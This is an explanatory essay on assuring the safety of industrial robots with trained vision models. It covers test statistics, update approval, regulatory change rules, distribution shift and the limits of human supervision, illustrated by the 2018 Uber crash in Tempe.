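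Further tests suggested that the models had partly memorised where objects were. Several coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the experimenters moved the target. When the experimenters changed the instruction from one object to another in the same scene, such as from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. Someone working beside such a robot could ask it for one object and have it reach across her for another.

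Newer models do better. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six open models under most of the same changes and found average success rates of 58.26% with altered camera views and 60.35% with changes to the robot. These are about twice the 2025 averages, although the models and the exact mix of tests differ. Even the model whose success rate fell least lost 11.21 points overall, and its lowest rate was 70.63%, with altered camera views.

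Engineers can do more about a change they expect. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), moving the cameras to positions absent from training lowered the success rate of π0.5, a later relative of π0, by 16 points in simulation, while the rate for a model designed for varying cameras fell by 0.81 points. Results on real robots are more uneven. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports trials from camera positions absent from training. A policy trained in the usual way on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at putting headphones on a stand, which needs fine alignment, and an improved policy succeeded in 14 of 30. The improved policy succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid.

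In the most careful of these experiments, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), the Toyota Research Institute trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 attempts for each combination of task, policy and condition. The trials were blind and in random order, so the people running them could not favour one policy. Success fell on most tasks when the team changed the surroundings. Initial training on many tasks made the drop smaller. In simulation, policies trained this way clearly beat single-task policies in 3 of 16 cases under normal conditions and in 10 of 16 under changed ones. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, so its absolute figures are a poor guide to how a robot on sale would perform.

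In one of its simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, a policy never moved the arm from its starting pose in 89 of 200 attempts under normal conditions. The fault did not appear when the team changed the surroundings. This would worry a safety engineer more than an ordinary failure, because someone may go in to see why the arm isn't moving.

All these experiments count unfinished tasks, most of which are harmless. A policy that misses the soup may close its gripper on air or swing its elbow into somebody standing nearby, and both count equally as failures in the success rate. The experiments therefore do not show how often such robots would injure people, only that a high score in one setting can be a poor guide to what the same frozen policy will do after a small change.

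### How many tests would be enough

Even without any shift, a perfect test record proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose a robot fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

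The thirty successes with the laptop lid are thus compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in ten.

Suppose a firm removes the fence from the picking cell and uses a camera model to stop the arm whenever a person enters. It tests the model on 10,000 entries and the model misses none. The upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03% per entry. At 200 entries a day, or 73,000 a year, the test cannot rule out about 22 misses a year, though the true number may be far lower, perhaps zero. To lower the bound to one miss a year, the firm would need about 219,000 entries without a miss, or three years of traffic at that cell. A single miss during the test would raise the requirement to about 346,000 entries.

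The test cases also have to be independent, and often they are not. If the 10,000 cases are 100 pictures each of 100 people walking in, the firm has tested closer to 100 cases, and the bound is nearer 3% than 0.03%.

If a robot runs for T hours without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is 3/T per hour. Supporting a rate below one in a million per hour, the limit for performance level d, therefore takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of one robot running day and night. A hundred robots could do it in under three and a half years if they all ran the same software in much the same surroundings. The maker would probably have updated them by then, and the hours run on the old version might not count for the new one.

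Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made this case for aircraft and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They first explained why software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and its faults are there from the first day, a question that applies equally to frozen robots. They argued that the surroundings feed the program a varying series of inputs, and nobody knows when it will reach one that the program handles wrongly. Failures therefore arrive as if at random, although nothing in the software has changed.

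They then considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy under test would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. When they extended the trend from a real debugging experiment, one program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

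Most industrial robots need nothing like one in a billion. Butler and Finelli call anything between one in a thousand and one in ten million per hour "moderate", and performance level d lies in that range. They also allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The expected test time is roughly

D = R × K × t / P

where K is the number of inputs per hour in use, t the length of the mission in hours, P the failure probability allowed for it, and R the time that one test takes. A system with ten inputs a second needs over a million years at a tenth of a second per test, but one with a single input a day needs 1.32 years, even for the one-in-a-billion target.

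The gate camera might benefit from this exception if one entry counts as one input. A computer that took a tenth of a second per entry could replay 219,000 recorded entries in about six hours. But somebody has to record them first and establish for each one whether a person was really there. In the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They think the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to whatever decides which answers are correct. A simulated warehouse adds the doubt of whether the simulated people look enough like real ones.

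Littlewood and Strigini reached their 1993 result by another route. They asked what someone who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours comes out as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Testing for longer while repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause errors most often are found and repaired first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

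### Prior evidence and restricted conditions

Before testing a robot, an engineer may already have evidence about how it will behave. The maker may have built similar machines, the program may be short, or this version may differ from the last by only a few lines. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence would change the calculation if it were strong. If a development method has produced n products and all of them met the requirement, someone who had no earlier view of the method should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the eleventh product falls short. Even this figure assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure likeness for software. They think combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

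They were also cautious about mathematical proof, because a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In the fertiliser factory, a proof that the arm moves only when the sensor responds could have been valid even if the description it relied on was wrong.

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults and insist on good practice instead. Others defend certification without proof of a one-in-a-billion failure probability because such proof is impossible. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension within IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, which recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still defended probabilities, but denied ever having set a numerical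 limit for all software. The reliability people can claim depends on the evidence and the system, which may be anything from a few lines of code with no operating system to air traffic control. Littlewood and Strigini also wanted more use of evidence that a program contains no faults at all.

Testing before use gives much stronger grounds for confidence in fixed rules than in trained models. The program behind "if the gate opens, cut the power" may be short enough for two engineers to check every path through it, so that a modest number of tests only has to add to confidence that is already well founded. Engineers can't check a camera model with millions of parameters in a comparable way. Its maker can point to other warehouses where the same model works, but this is good evidence only if the cartons, the lighting and the people's clothes are much the same.

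The other reply is to make the surroundings match the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure always applies to a program in a particular environment, and a firm can control much of an industrial robot's environment. It can bolt the camera down, shield the pallet from daylight and accept only the carton types it has tested. This keeps Q(k) close to P(k) in the earlier formula. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports similar advice from a workshop on inspection robots with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive. The participants wanted a safety case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. They also wanted a complete and correct description of the conditions the robot may work in, and tests under restricted conditions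 before wider use.

If the model is frozen, restricting the robot's operating conditions is the better response, because engineers can check whether a bracket is tight much more easily than they can check a million parameters. This only works while the restriction holds. A hood over the pallet keeps the sun out even if nobody remembers why it is there, but a rule against black cartons depends on the person at the loading door, who may have a lorry waiting and not know that a box's colour affects the robot.

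## Approving changes to rules and trained models

The second premise of the argument for procedures was that a robot's behaviour changes only through an approved update, and that approval catches harmful changes. Even a robot that never learns at work gets many updates. A customer may want a different stacking pattern, a supplier may close a security hole, or engineers may retrain a camera model that keeps missing people in winter coats. Update approval means that an authorised person or body must agree to each change before it goes into use.

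Approval matters most if the picking cell has no fence and relies on a camera model to detect people, because a bad update could then lead directly to an injury.

### How an approval works

A careful approval starts with a version record that lists everything that determines what the robot does, including the program, the parameter file, the training pictures, the camera settings and the score below which the code discards a detection. For each file, a computer can calculate a checksum, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single parameter. If the controller is set to load only files whose checksums are on the approved list, it helps enforce the rule against unapproved changes. Otherwise, the rule depends entirely on people following it.

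Engineers then carry out an impact analysis, which means working out what else the change could affect. Suppose someone edits one number in the program and raises the arm's speed *v* from 1 to 1.5 metres per second. If the arm takes 0.2 seconds to react to a stop command and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, its stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.2v + v²/10

This grows from 0.3 to 0.525 metres. The camera now has to detect people more than 20 centimetres further away, although nobody has changed the camera model.

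Engineers next run regression tests, repeating the tests that earlier versions passed to find out whether the change has broken something that used to work. A good test collection grows over the years, because every near miss on the floor becomes a new case. Engineers also run the new version and the approved one on the same pictures and compare the results case by case.

A limited trial can follow in "shadow mode", in which the new model processes live pictures while the approved model still controls the arm. Engineers examine every case in which the two disagree, but this does not reveal people whom both models miss. Trials also tend to be short. At 200 entries a day, a week yields 1,400 entries, and by the 3/n calculation a week without a miss is still consistent with more than 150 misses a year.

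The person who approves a change should not be the engineer who trained the model or the manager who needs the line running. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a checking procedure that evaluated its own changes could learn to meet its own standard without getting any better. They therefore call for a separate evaluator, with tasks that the training process cannot read, train on or modify. A warehouse can have the same problem with frozen models. If engineers add the test pictures that the model got wrong to the training set, the next result on that test will overstate the model's performance.

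The firm also needs to keep the previously approved version ready to reload, and to decide beforehand who may order the reload and on what evidence. Reloading the old version does not always restore the old behaviour. If the firm installed a new camera along with the new model, for example, the old model would have to run on images from a camera that nobody has tested it with.

### Edited rules and retrained models

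Impact analysis works much better for edited rules than for retrained models. When an engineer changes a stored point in the arm's program, she can search for every line that uses it. If the gate logic runs on a separate safety controller that never reads that point, she can rule out an effect on the gate. She may still overlook something, such as an extra calculation that slows the control loop, but she has a finite list to check.

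Retraining adjusts all the parameters together. Suppose one training step on a picture of a winter coat changes them by a small amount Δθ. For any other picture *x*, the model's output then changes by about

∇*f*(*x*) · Δθ

where ∇*f*(*x*) lists how strongly the output for *x* depends on each parameter. Nearly every parameter contributes a little to nearly every picture, so the product is rarely exactly zero. Most of these shifts are too small to matter. But if a woman in a T-shirt used to score 0.81 as a person and now scores 0.79, code that discards everything below 0.8 will discard her.

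The engineers therefore know why they retrained the model but not on which pictures it will make new errors. Even two training runs on the same pictures can produce models with different errors, because training commonly starts from random parameters and uses the pictures in random order.

Some changes to a system with a trained model are easier to reason about. If the engineers leave the model alone and lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the code keeps every detection it kept before and may add others. On any given picture, the system therefore cannot miss more people than before, but it may raise more false alarms. The engineers would still have to measure how many more false alarms it raises.

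### A better score with new errors

Suppose the approved model misses 20 of 1,000 people in a test, and the retrained model misses 15. Of those 15, the approved model had detected 8. The full comparison looks like this:

| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model detects** | 972 | 8 |
| **Old model misses** | 13 | 7 |

Engineers call the 8 cases "negative flips", meaning cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The average does not show them because it reflects only the net improvement of 5. An update with 5 corrections and no new errors would give the same average.

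The improvement itself is also uncertain. The two models disagree on 21 people, and if they were equally good overall, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Twenty-one tosses give a split at least as uneven as 13 to 8 about 38% of the time, so the result is quite compatible with luck. The 95% confidence interval points the same way:

0.5 ± 1.96 × √21/10 ≈ 0.5 ± 0.9 percentage points

The new model could be anything from 0.4 points worse to 1.4 points better. If the true rates were those in the table, the firm would need a test with about 6,600 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model is better.

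A larger test would show which model misses fewer people, but the approver also needs to know which people each model misses. The 13 corrections may involve people at the edge of the picture, several metres from the arm, while the 8 new misses involve people kneeling beside the pallet. In that case, the update would make the cell more dangerous even though the model's score improved. Workers may also have adapted to the old model's errors, and they would have no such habits for the new ones. For example, if everyone knows that the old model misses people carrying a large box in front of them, they put the box down before going near the arm.

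The approver should therefore look at the eight pictures, which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A rule that forbids negative flips altogether would probably block most retrained models, and a model with none on the test could still have some in use. Another option is to run both models and stop the arm if either detects a person. On this test, the pair would miss only the 7 people that both models miss, but the arm would also stop for false alarms from either model.

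### How small losses add up

No test of reasonable size can prove that two models are equally good, so approvers often accept a new version if the evidence shows that it is at most slightly worse than the old one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the approvers allow a margin of half a point, the retrained model above would just pass, because its confidence interval extends only to 0.4 points worse than the old model.

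If each later update lowers detection by the full half point allowed, a model that at first detects 98% of people will detect 93% after ten updates, and its misses will rise from 20 to 70 in every 1,000 people. Each approver could correctly have recorded that the new version was within the margin of the previous one.

If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, and then becomes the standard for the next, treatment can get worse step by step. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same would happen to medical software that its makers keep updating. They simulated software that classifies patients as sick or healthy, and measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients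 it clears). To pass a comparison, an update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

Each simulation ran 50 times. In one, each version the maker proposed was 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The two measures switched places with each update, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In another, the proposed versions first improved, then went through alternating periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version, in percent. The results for specificity were almost the same.

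| Approval policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Approve everything | not shown (becomes useless) | 71.1 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| The same, with more room for approvals after proven improvements | 77.7 | 79.9 |

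During the steady decline, comparing each update only with the last approved version let through about nine updates, which together lost seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented this but worked poorly once the software had improved, because a later version could lose most of the gains and still pass by matching the fairly poor original.

The policies that compared each update with every approved version did well in both simulations. They start with the oldest version and stop at the first comparison that the update fails. They also limit how many bad updates may be approved over a period, since wrong approvals accumulate with repeated testing. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, on average one of every twenty bad updates tested will be approved.

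Refusing all updates can also leave a model less accurate. In a simulation where the maker kept retraining on a growing set of patients, sensitivity stayed at 57.4% under a policy of never updating, but reached about 95% under every other policy. A firm that refuses all updates to its person detector may likewise keep errors it could have removed.

These results come from simulated patients and a generous margin, so they show how approval policies can fail but give little evidence of how often robots get worse in this way. The policies also assume fairly stable conditions. When Feng and colleagues let the relative quality of the versions change over time, comparing with all approved versions gave an average sensitivity of 68.7%, while never updating gave 71.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier protection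 against bio-creep holds only if the data distribution stays the same, and studies policies for changing conditions.

A robot's owner can keep the first approved version and the best later one as references, and compare every candidate with both on the same test. Zhou and colleagues advise that when a test set grows, engineers should either retest the earlier versions on the new set or compare versions on a part of the set that never changes. The unchanging part becomes outdated, so the owner also needs recent pictures.

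### Plans approved in advance

Feng and colleagues were responding to a proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which until then had approved only medical algorithms that stay the same after approval. The FDA has since developed the proposal into a scheme. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

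A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, which must be specific, testable and within the device's intended use. The second explains where new data will come from, how engineers will keep the test data separate, when they will retrain, what results a new version must reach, and how users will learn of the change. The third assesses benefits and risks. In slides from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare the device with each change implemented against the unchanged device, then discuss how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. A manufacturer who did this properly would notice if ten changes each caused a loss of half a point.

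Many manufacturers bring a device onto the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold. Under the December 2024 text of the guidance, if the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan. A changed version can become the standard for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

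The slides give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. A retrained version that works 20% faster and performs as well as the original, statistically speaking, needs no new submission. A version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug does need one, because the plan does not mention it. (Equal average performance could still hide lesions that only the original would have found.)

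The plan is optional, but a manufacturer who has one must follow it. Departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and US law prohibits selling such devices across state lines.

A robot supplier could write a similar plan for a person detector. It might allow retraining only on pictures from the same type of camera, keep a sealed set of test pictures from warehouses that supplied no training pictures, and reject any version more than half a point worse than the first. The medical scheme also has an outside reviewer with specialist staff and the power to refuse, which a warehouse usually lacks.

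### Approvers who cannot judge the update

In a warehouse, the person who approves an update may be a site manager with a release note that lists "improved detection accuracy". To judge the update, the manager would need to know how many people were in the test, whether they dressed like people on this site, which of them the new model misses, and how it compares with the first version. If the note omits this information, the manager can only decide whether to trust the supplier.

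A signature then adds very little, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and a manager approves 99% of the good ones and 95% of the harmful ones. Among the approved updates, the harmful share is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%

Without approval, 10% of installed updates would have been harmful. An approver who rejected four out of five harmful updates would reduce that to about 2.2%, but both sites would have the same completed form on file.

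In *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) expect people involved in assurance to need more technical skill, and call for better training of developers and certifiers. They also argue that assurance before sale will not be enough once users can easily update a robot's software, and that slow certification cannot keep up with frequent updates. They would automate much of the work, though someone would still have to choose the tests and limits. Software would continually check whether robots comply with the rules, except in places with poor communications, such as underground mines.

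Remote updates can bypass the local approver. A supplier might send a new file overnight, for example, so that staff start work the next morning beside a robot with a different person detector. The supplier probably understands the model better than anyone on site, but it may not know that the warehouse has moved a camera. It is therefore sensible for the supplier to test the model and disclose the results, including the negative flips, and for the site to confirm that its own conditions match the tested ones. The controller should also hold back any new file until the site releases it. Delaying an update is risky if it closes a security hole that would let an outsider control the arm, so the firm needs a quick route for urgent fixes.

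An approval procedure that covers only new software would miss changes that users make through the settings. For example, a shift leader who is tired of false stops might raise the threshold for detecting people from 0.8 to 0.9. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes a similar case with recruitment software. A personnel department changes the scoring weights and the cut-off through the vendor's menu, which may shift the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

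### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, the successor to the Machinery Directive, has to draw a line between ordinary changes and changes that call for a new assessment of the machine. It calls the latter "substantial modifications", and whoever makes one takes on the duties of a manufacturer for what they changed. The change may be physical or digital, and it has to take place after the machine has gone on the market or into service. It is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

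1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. As a result, the machine needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or further measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose the warehouse's own engineer retrains the person detector, which the supplier never planned for. The new model misses people beside the pallet, so the cell now needs a light curtain connected to the stop circuit. This would seem to be a substantial modification. If the supplier sends the same model as part of an update programme planned from the start, the change is not a substantial modification, because the supplier planned it, even though it puts the same people at risk. The supplier's other duties still apply.

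The test also assumes that somebody has assessed the risk correctly. An engineer who sees only that misses fell from 20 to 15 has no obvious reason to think the cell needs a light curtain.

The EU's AI Act separately defines a substantial modification as an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. CERRE observes that later changes are therefore judged against the assessment made before sale, and that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. The more changes they anticipate at the start, the fewer they have to reassess later. A machine manufacturer has much the same incentive under the words "foresee or plan". A long list of planned changes is useful if the manufacturer has set limits and tests for each, as it must in an FDA plan, but is of little use if it contains only a statement that the software may improve.

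### Changes that trigger no approval

Approval procedures and the EU's test are both triggered by a change to the machine or its software. They therefore miss distribution shift, which makes the second premise false without any update. The people who cause the shift often have nothing to do with the robot.

| Change | Who might decide on it | Possible effect in the picking cell |
|---|---|---|
| New lamps | Building maintenance | People at the edge of the picture stand in deeper shadow |
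| Goods wrapped in shiny film | A customer | Reflections hide the edges of boxes or the legs of a person behind them |
| A longer gripper | A maintenance technician | The arm reaches further and blocks part of the camera's view |
| Dark rain jackets | The purchasing department | People stand out less against the floor |

The effect can easily be larger than that of an update. Suppose the approved model misses 2% of people in ordinary clothes and 10% of people in the new jackets, and 30% of the staff wear them. The overall share of misses becomes

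0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

The jackets have added 2.4 percentage points, nearly five times the difference between the old and new models in the earlier test. Yet the version record is unchanged, every checksum matches, and nobody has asked for approval.

A fixed rule can also fail without being changed. Some light sensors send a beam to a reflector and register an object when the beam stops coming back. An object wrapped in shiny film can reflect enough light that the sensor doesn't register it, and a robot arm with the rule "if the beam is broken, stop" then keeps moving.

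An approved update to one system can also count as a change in another system's surroundings. CERRE gives a hypothetical example of a hospital where one program estimates a patient's risk before an operation and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The supplier of the first program improves it under a plan declared in advance. The second program, though unchanged, may then perform worse because the risk scores it receives no longer mean quite what they did when engineers tested it. A picking cell has similar connections. If the camera's maker changes how the camera compresses pictures, the person detector gets different input from the same scene.

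A firm can extend its list of changes that need approval to include new lamps, packaging, tools and work clothes. This is worth doing for the obvious cases, especially tools, since a longer gripper changes the arm's reach even if the camera is unaffected. The other cases are harder because people outside the robot team would have to recognise which changes matter. For example, a purchasing clerk would have to know that new jackets can affect the robot's camera system. The firm also can't list every change that might matter.

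Regular checks of the robot itself depend less on anyone's foresight. At the start of each shift, staff could place a mannequin in the current work clothes beside the pallet, and the controller would keep the arm from starting until the camera detected it. This would catch a dirty lens, a displaced camera or a failed lamp, and perhaps a failure to detect the jackets, if staff remember to put one on the mannequin. The check covers only one pose in one place, so a pass does not show that the camera will detect someone crouching behind a pallet later in the shift.

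## Human supervision of a working robot

The third premise of the argument for procedures was that a supervisor can recognise danger and stop the robot in time. If so, supervision makes up for much of what testing and update approval miss. A supervisor standing at the fence with a hand near the emergency stop can prevent an injury even if nobody tested the camera model on torn cartons. In the formula h = r × e × (1 − s), *s* is the share of dangerous movements near people that the supervisor stops in time.

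Several conditions have to hold at the moment of danger:

- She can see the hazard, including anyone behind the pallet.
- She is paying attention to it.
- She understands what the robot is about to do well enough to recognise a wrong movement.
- There is still time to stop it.
- The stop control works and is within her reach.
- She feels free to use it, even though every stop costs production.

If each of the six conditions held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the supervisor would stop 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the dangerous movements. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that participants at the British regulators' workshop on inspection robots called for evidence that operators can intervene effectively. A job description that says "monitors the robot" would hardly count as such evidence. The participants also named reduced situational awareness (a weaker grasp of what is going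 on) as a problem for people who work with robots.

### The time budget

Suppose a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a wrong movement, decide to act and press the stop button. A tool moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time, before braking begins. At 0.25 metres per second it travels less than 0.4 metres.

The arm also needs time to stop. With the braking figures used earlier for the picking cell (0.2 seconds to react to the stop command, then a slowdown of 5 metres per second every second), the time left for the supervisor is

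t = D/v − v/10 − 0.2

Here *v* is the speed of the tool and *D* is its distance from the person in danger when the movement first looks wrong. The table gives *t* in seconds for a tool heading straight for someone.

| Distance to the person | Tool at 0.25 m/s | Tool at 1 m/s | Tool at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.8 | 0.2 | none |
| 1 m | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 m | 7.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

When the arm moves at 2 metres per second, a supervisor who takes 1.5 seconds to react is too late at every distance in the table. At half a metre, even an instant reaction would be too late, because the arm takes more than half a metre to stop.

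The table also makes supervision look more effective than it is, because it counts time only from when the movement looks wrong. If the camera model has misclassified a crouching man as a box, the arm moves towards him as it would towards a box. The supervisor has to notice the man and work out where the arm is going, and by then it may have covered half the distance.

A supervisor is much more likely to prevent harm when danger builds up slowly. A visitor who walks towards an open gate at 1.5 metres per second from 6 metres away gives the supervisor 4 seconds to react. A stack of boxes may lean for a minute before it falls. In a cell with a fast robot, a supervisor can therefore do a lot to keep people out but very little to protect someone already within reach of the arm.

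### Programming inside the fence

People stand beside a powered robot when they program it by hand. A technician moves the arm to a point, stores the point and moves on to the next, often with her face close to the gripper to check the alignment. To reduce the risk, ISO's robot standard limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second in the manual mode normally used for this work and requires a hold-to-run enabling switch.

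At this low speed, if the arm starts towards the person supervising it from half a metre away, she has 1.8 seconds to react. Her hand is already on the switch, so she needs less time to stop the arm. Such switches usually have three positions, and the arm moves only in the middle one. Letting go stops it, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may clench her hand instead of opening it.

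The other conditions also hold. She is close enough to see the arm, she knows where it should go because she has just commanded the movement, and her task keeps her attention on it. Production has already stopped, so another stop loses no output. Supervision works here because the designers arranged the task around what a person can do and the controller enforces the speed limit.

A stop switch does not fully protect an operator working near a slow-moving robot arm. If the arm is 30 centimetres from pressing her against a steel post, she has only about one second to react, and a heavy arm can crush someone even at low speed. She therefore needs an escape route as well as the switch. None of this applies to a supervisor who watches the same arm run at full speed all afternoon.

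### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a converted Volvo, and an employee in the driver's seat was responsible for watching it and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and cameras.

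The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Such driving systems usually use trained models to classify objects. Fixed rules then predicted where each object would go. One rule discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, and another treated unknown objects as stationary. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

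| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will stay in the next lane |
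| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. The operator was therefore the main protection in an emergency, and she got her first warning when the car was less than four metres from the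 woman.

An attentive operator would probably have had enough time. NTSB investigators visited the road at night and found the lighting sufficient. They estimated that the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The lower figure starts from the point where the car left a curve, 243 feet (74 metres) before the crash site. This estimate seems cautious, because a braking car covers only about half as much ground as one travelling at constant speed. A calculation from the distance and the road's measured grip gives about 2.6 seconds.

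While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the almost three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier, without incident.

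The operator had completed a three-week course, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award a few months earlier. Uber's rules banned phones and told operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Uber also had a camera pointing at her, but its supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at the recordings. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

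Uber's rules for taking over also made the operator's task harder. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not when the car merely misclassified something. An operator who follows that rule waits while the software makes errors, which uses up part of the 2 to 4 seconds she has.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. It also examined the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled in autonomous mode, partly because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and no response from the driver. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 cases and slowed to under 10 mph in the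 other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reconstructed the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

### Why people stop watching

The employee involved in the crash had been watching television at work. The NTSB, which does not assign blame in its investigations, called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Automation complacency is the tendency to pay too little attention to an automated system, usually because it so rarely fails.

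Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then give people the job of watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Citing research on vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She added that operators lose manual skills they seldom use, but may need unusual skill to take over because something has already gone wrong.

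In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later experiments and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh shows how much other tasks affect people's ability to supervise automation. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching these faults than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants detected the missed faults very efficiently in both conditions.

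The automation in that laboratory failed far more often than a working robot would, and no one could get hurt, so the results don't provide a value of *s* for a warehouse. They suggest that a supervisor with no other duties will do better than one who also prints labels and answers the phone. But a warehouse is likely to give the supervisor other work, because paying someone only to watch a robot that almost never fails seems wasteful.

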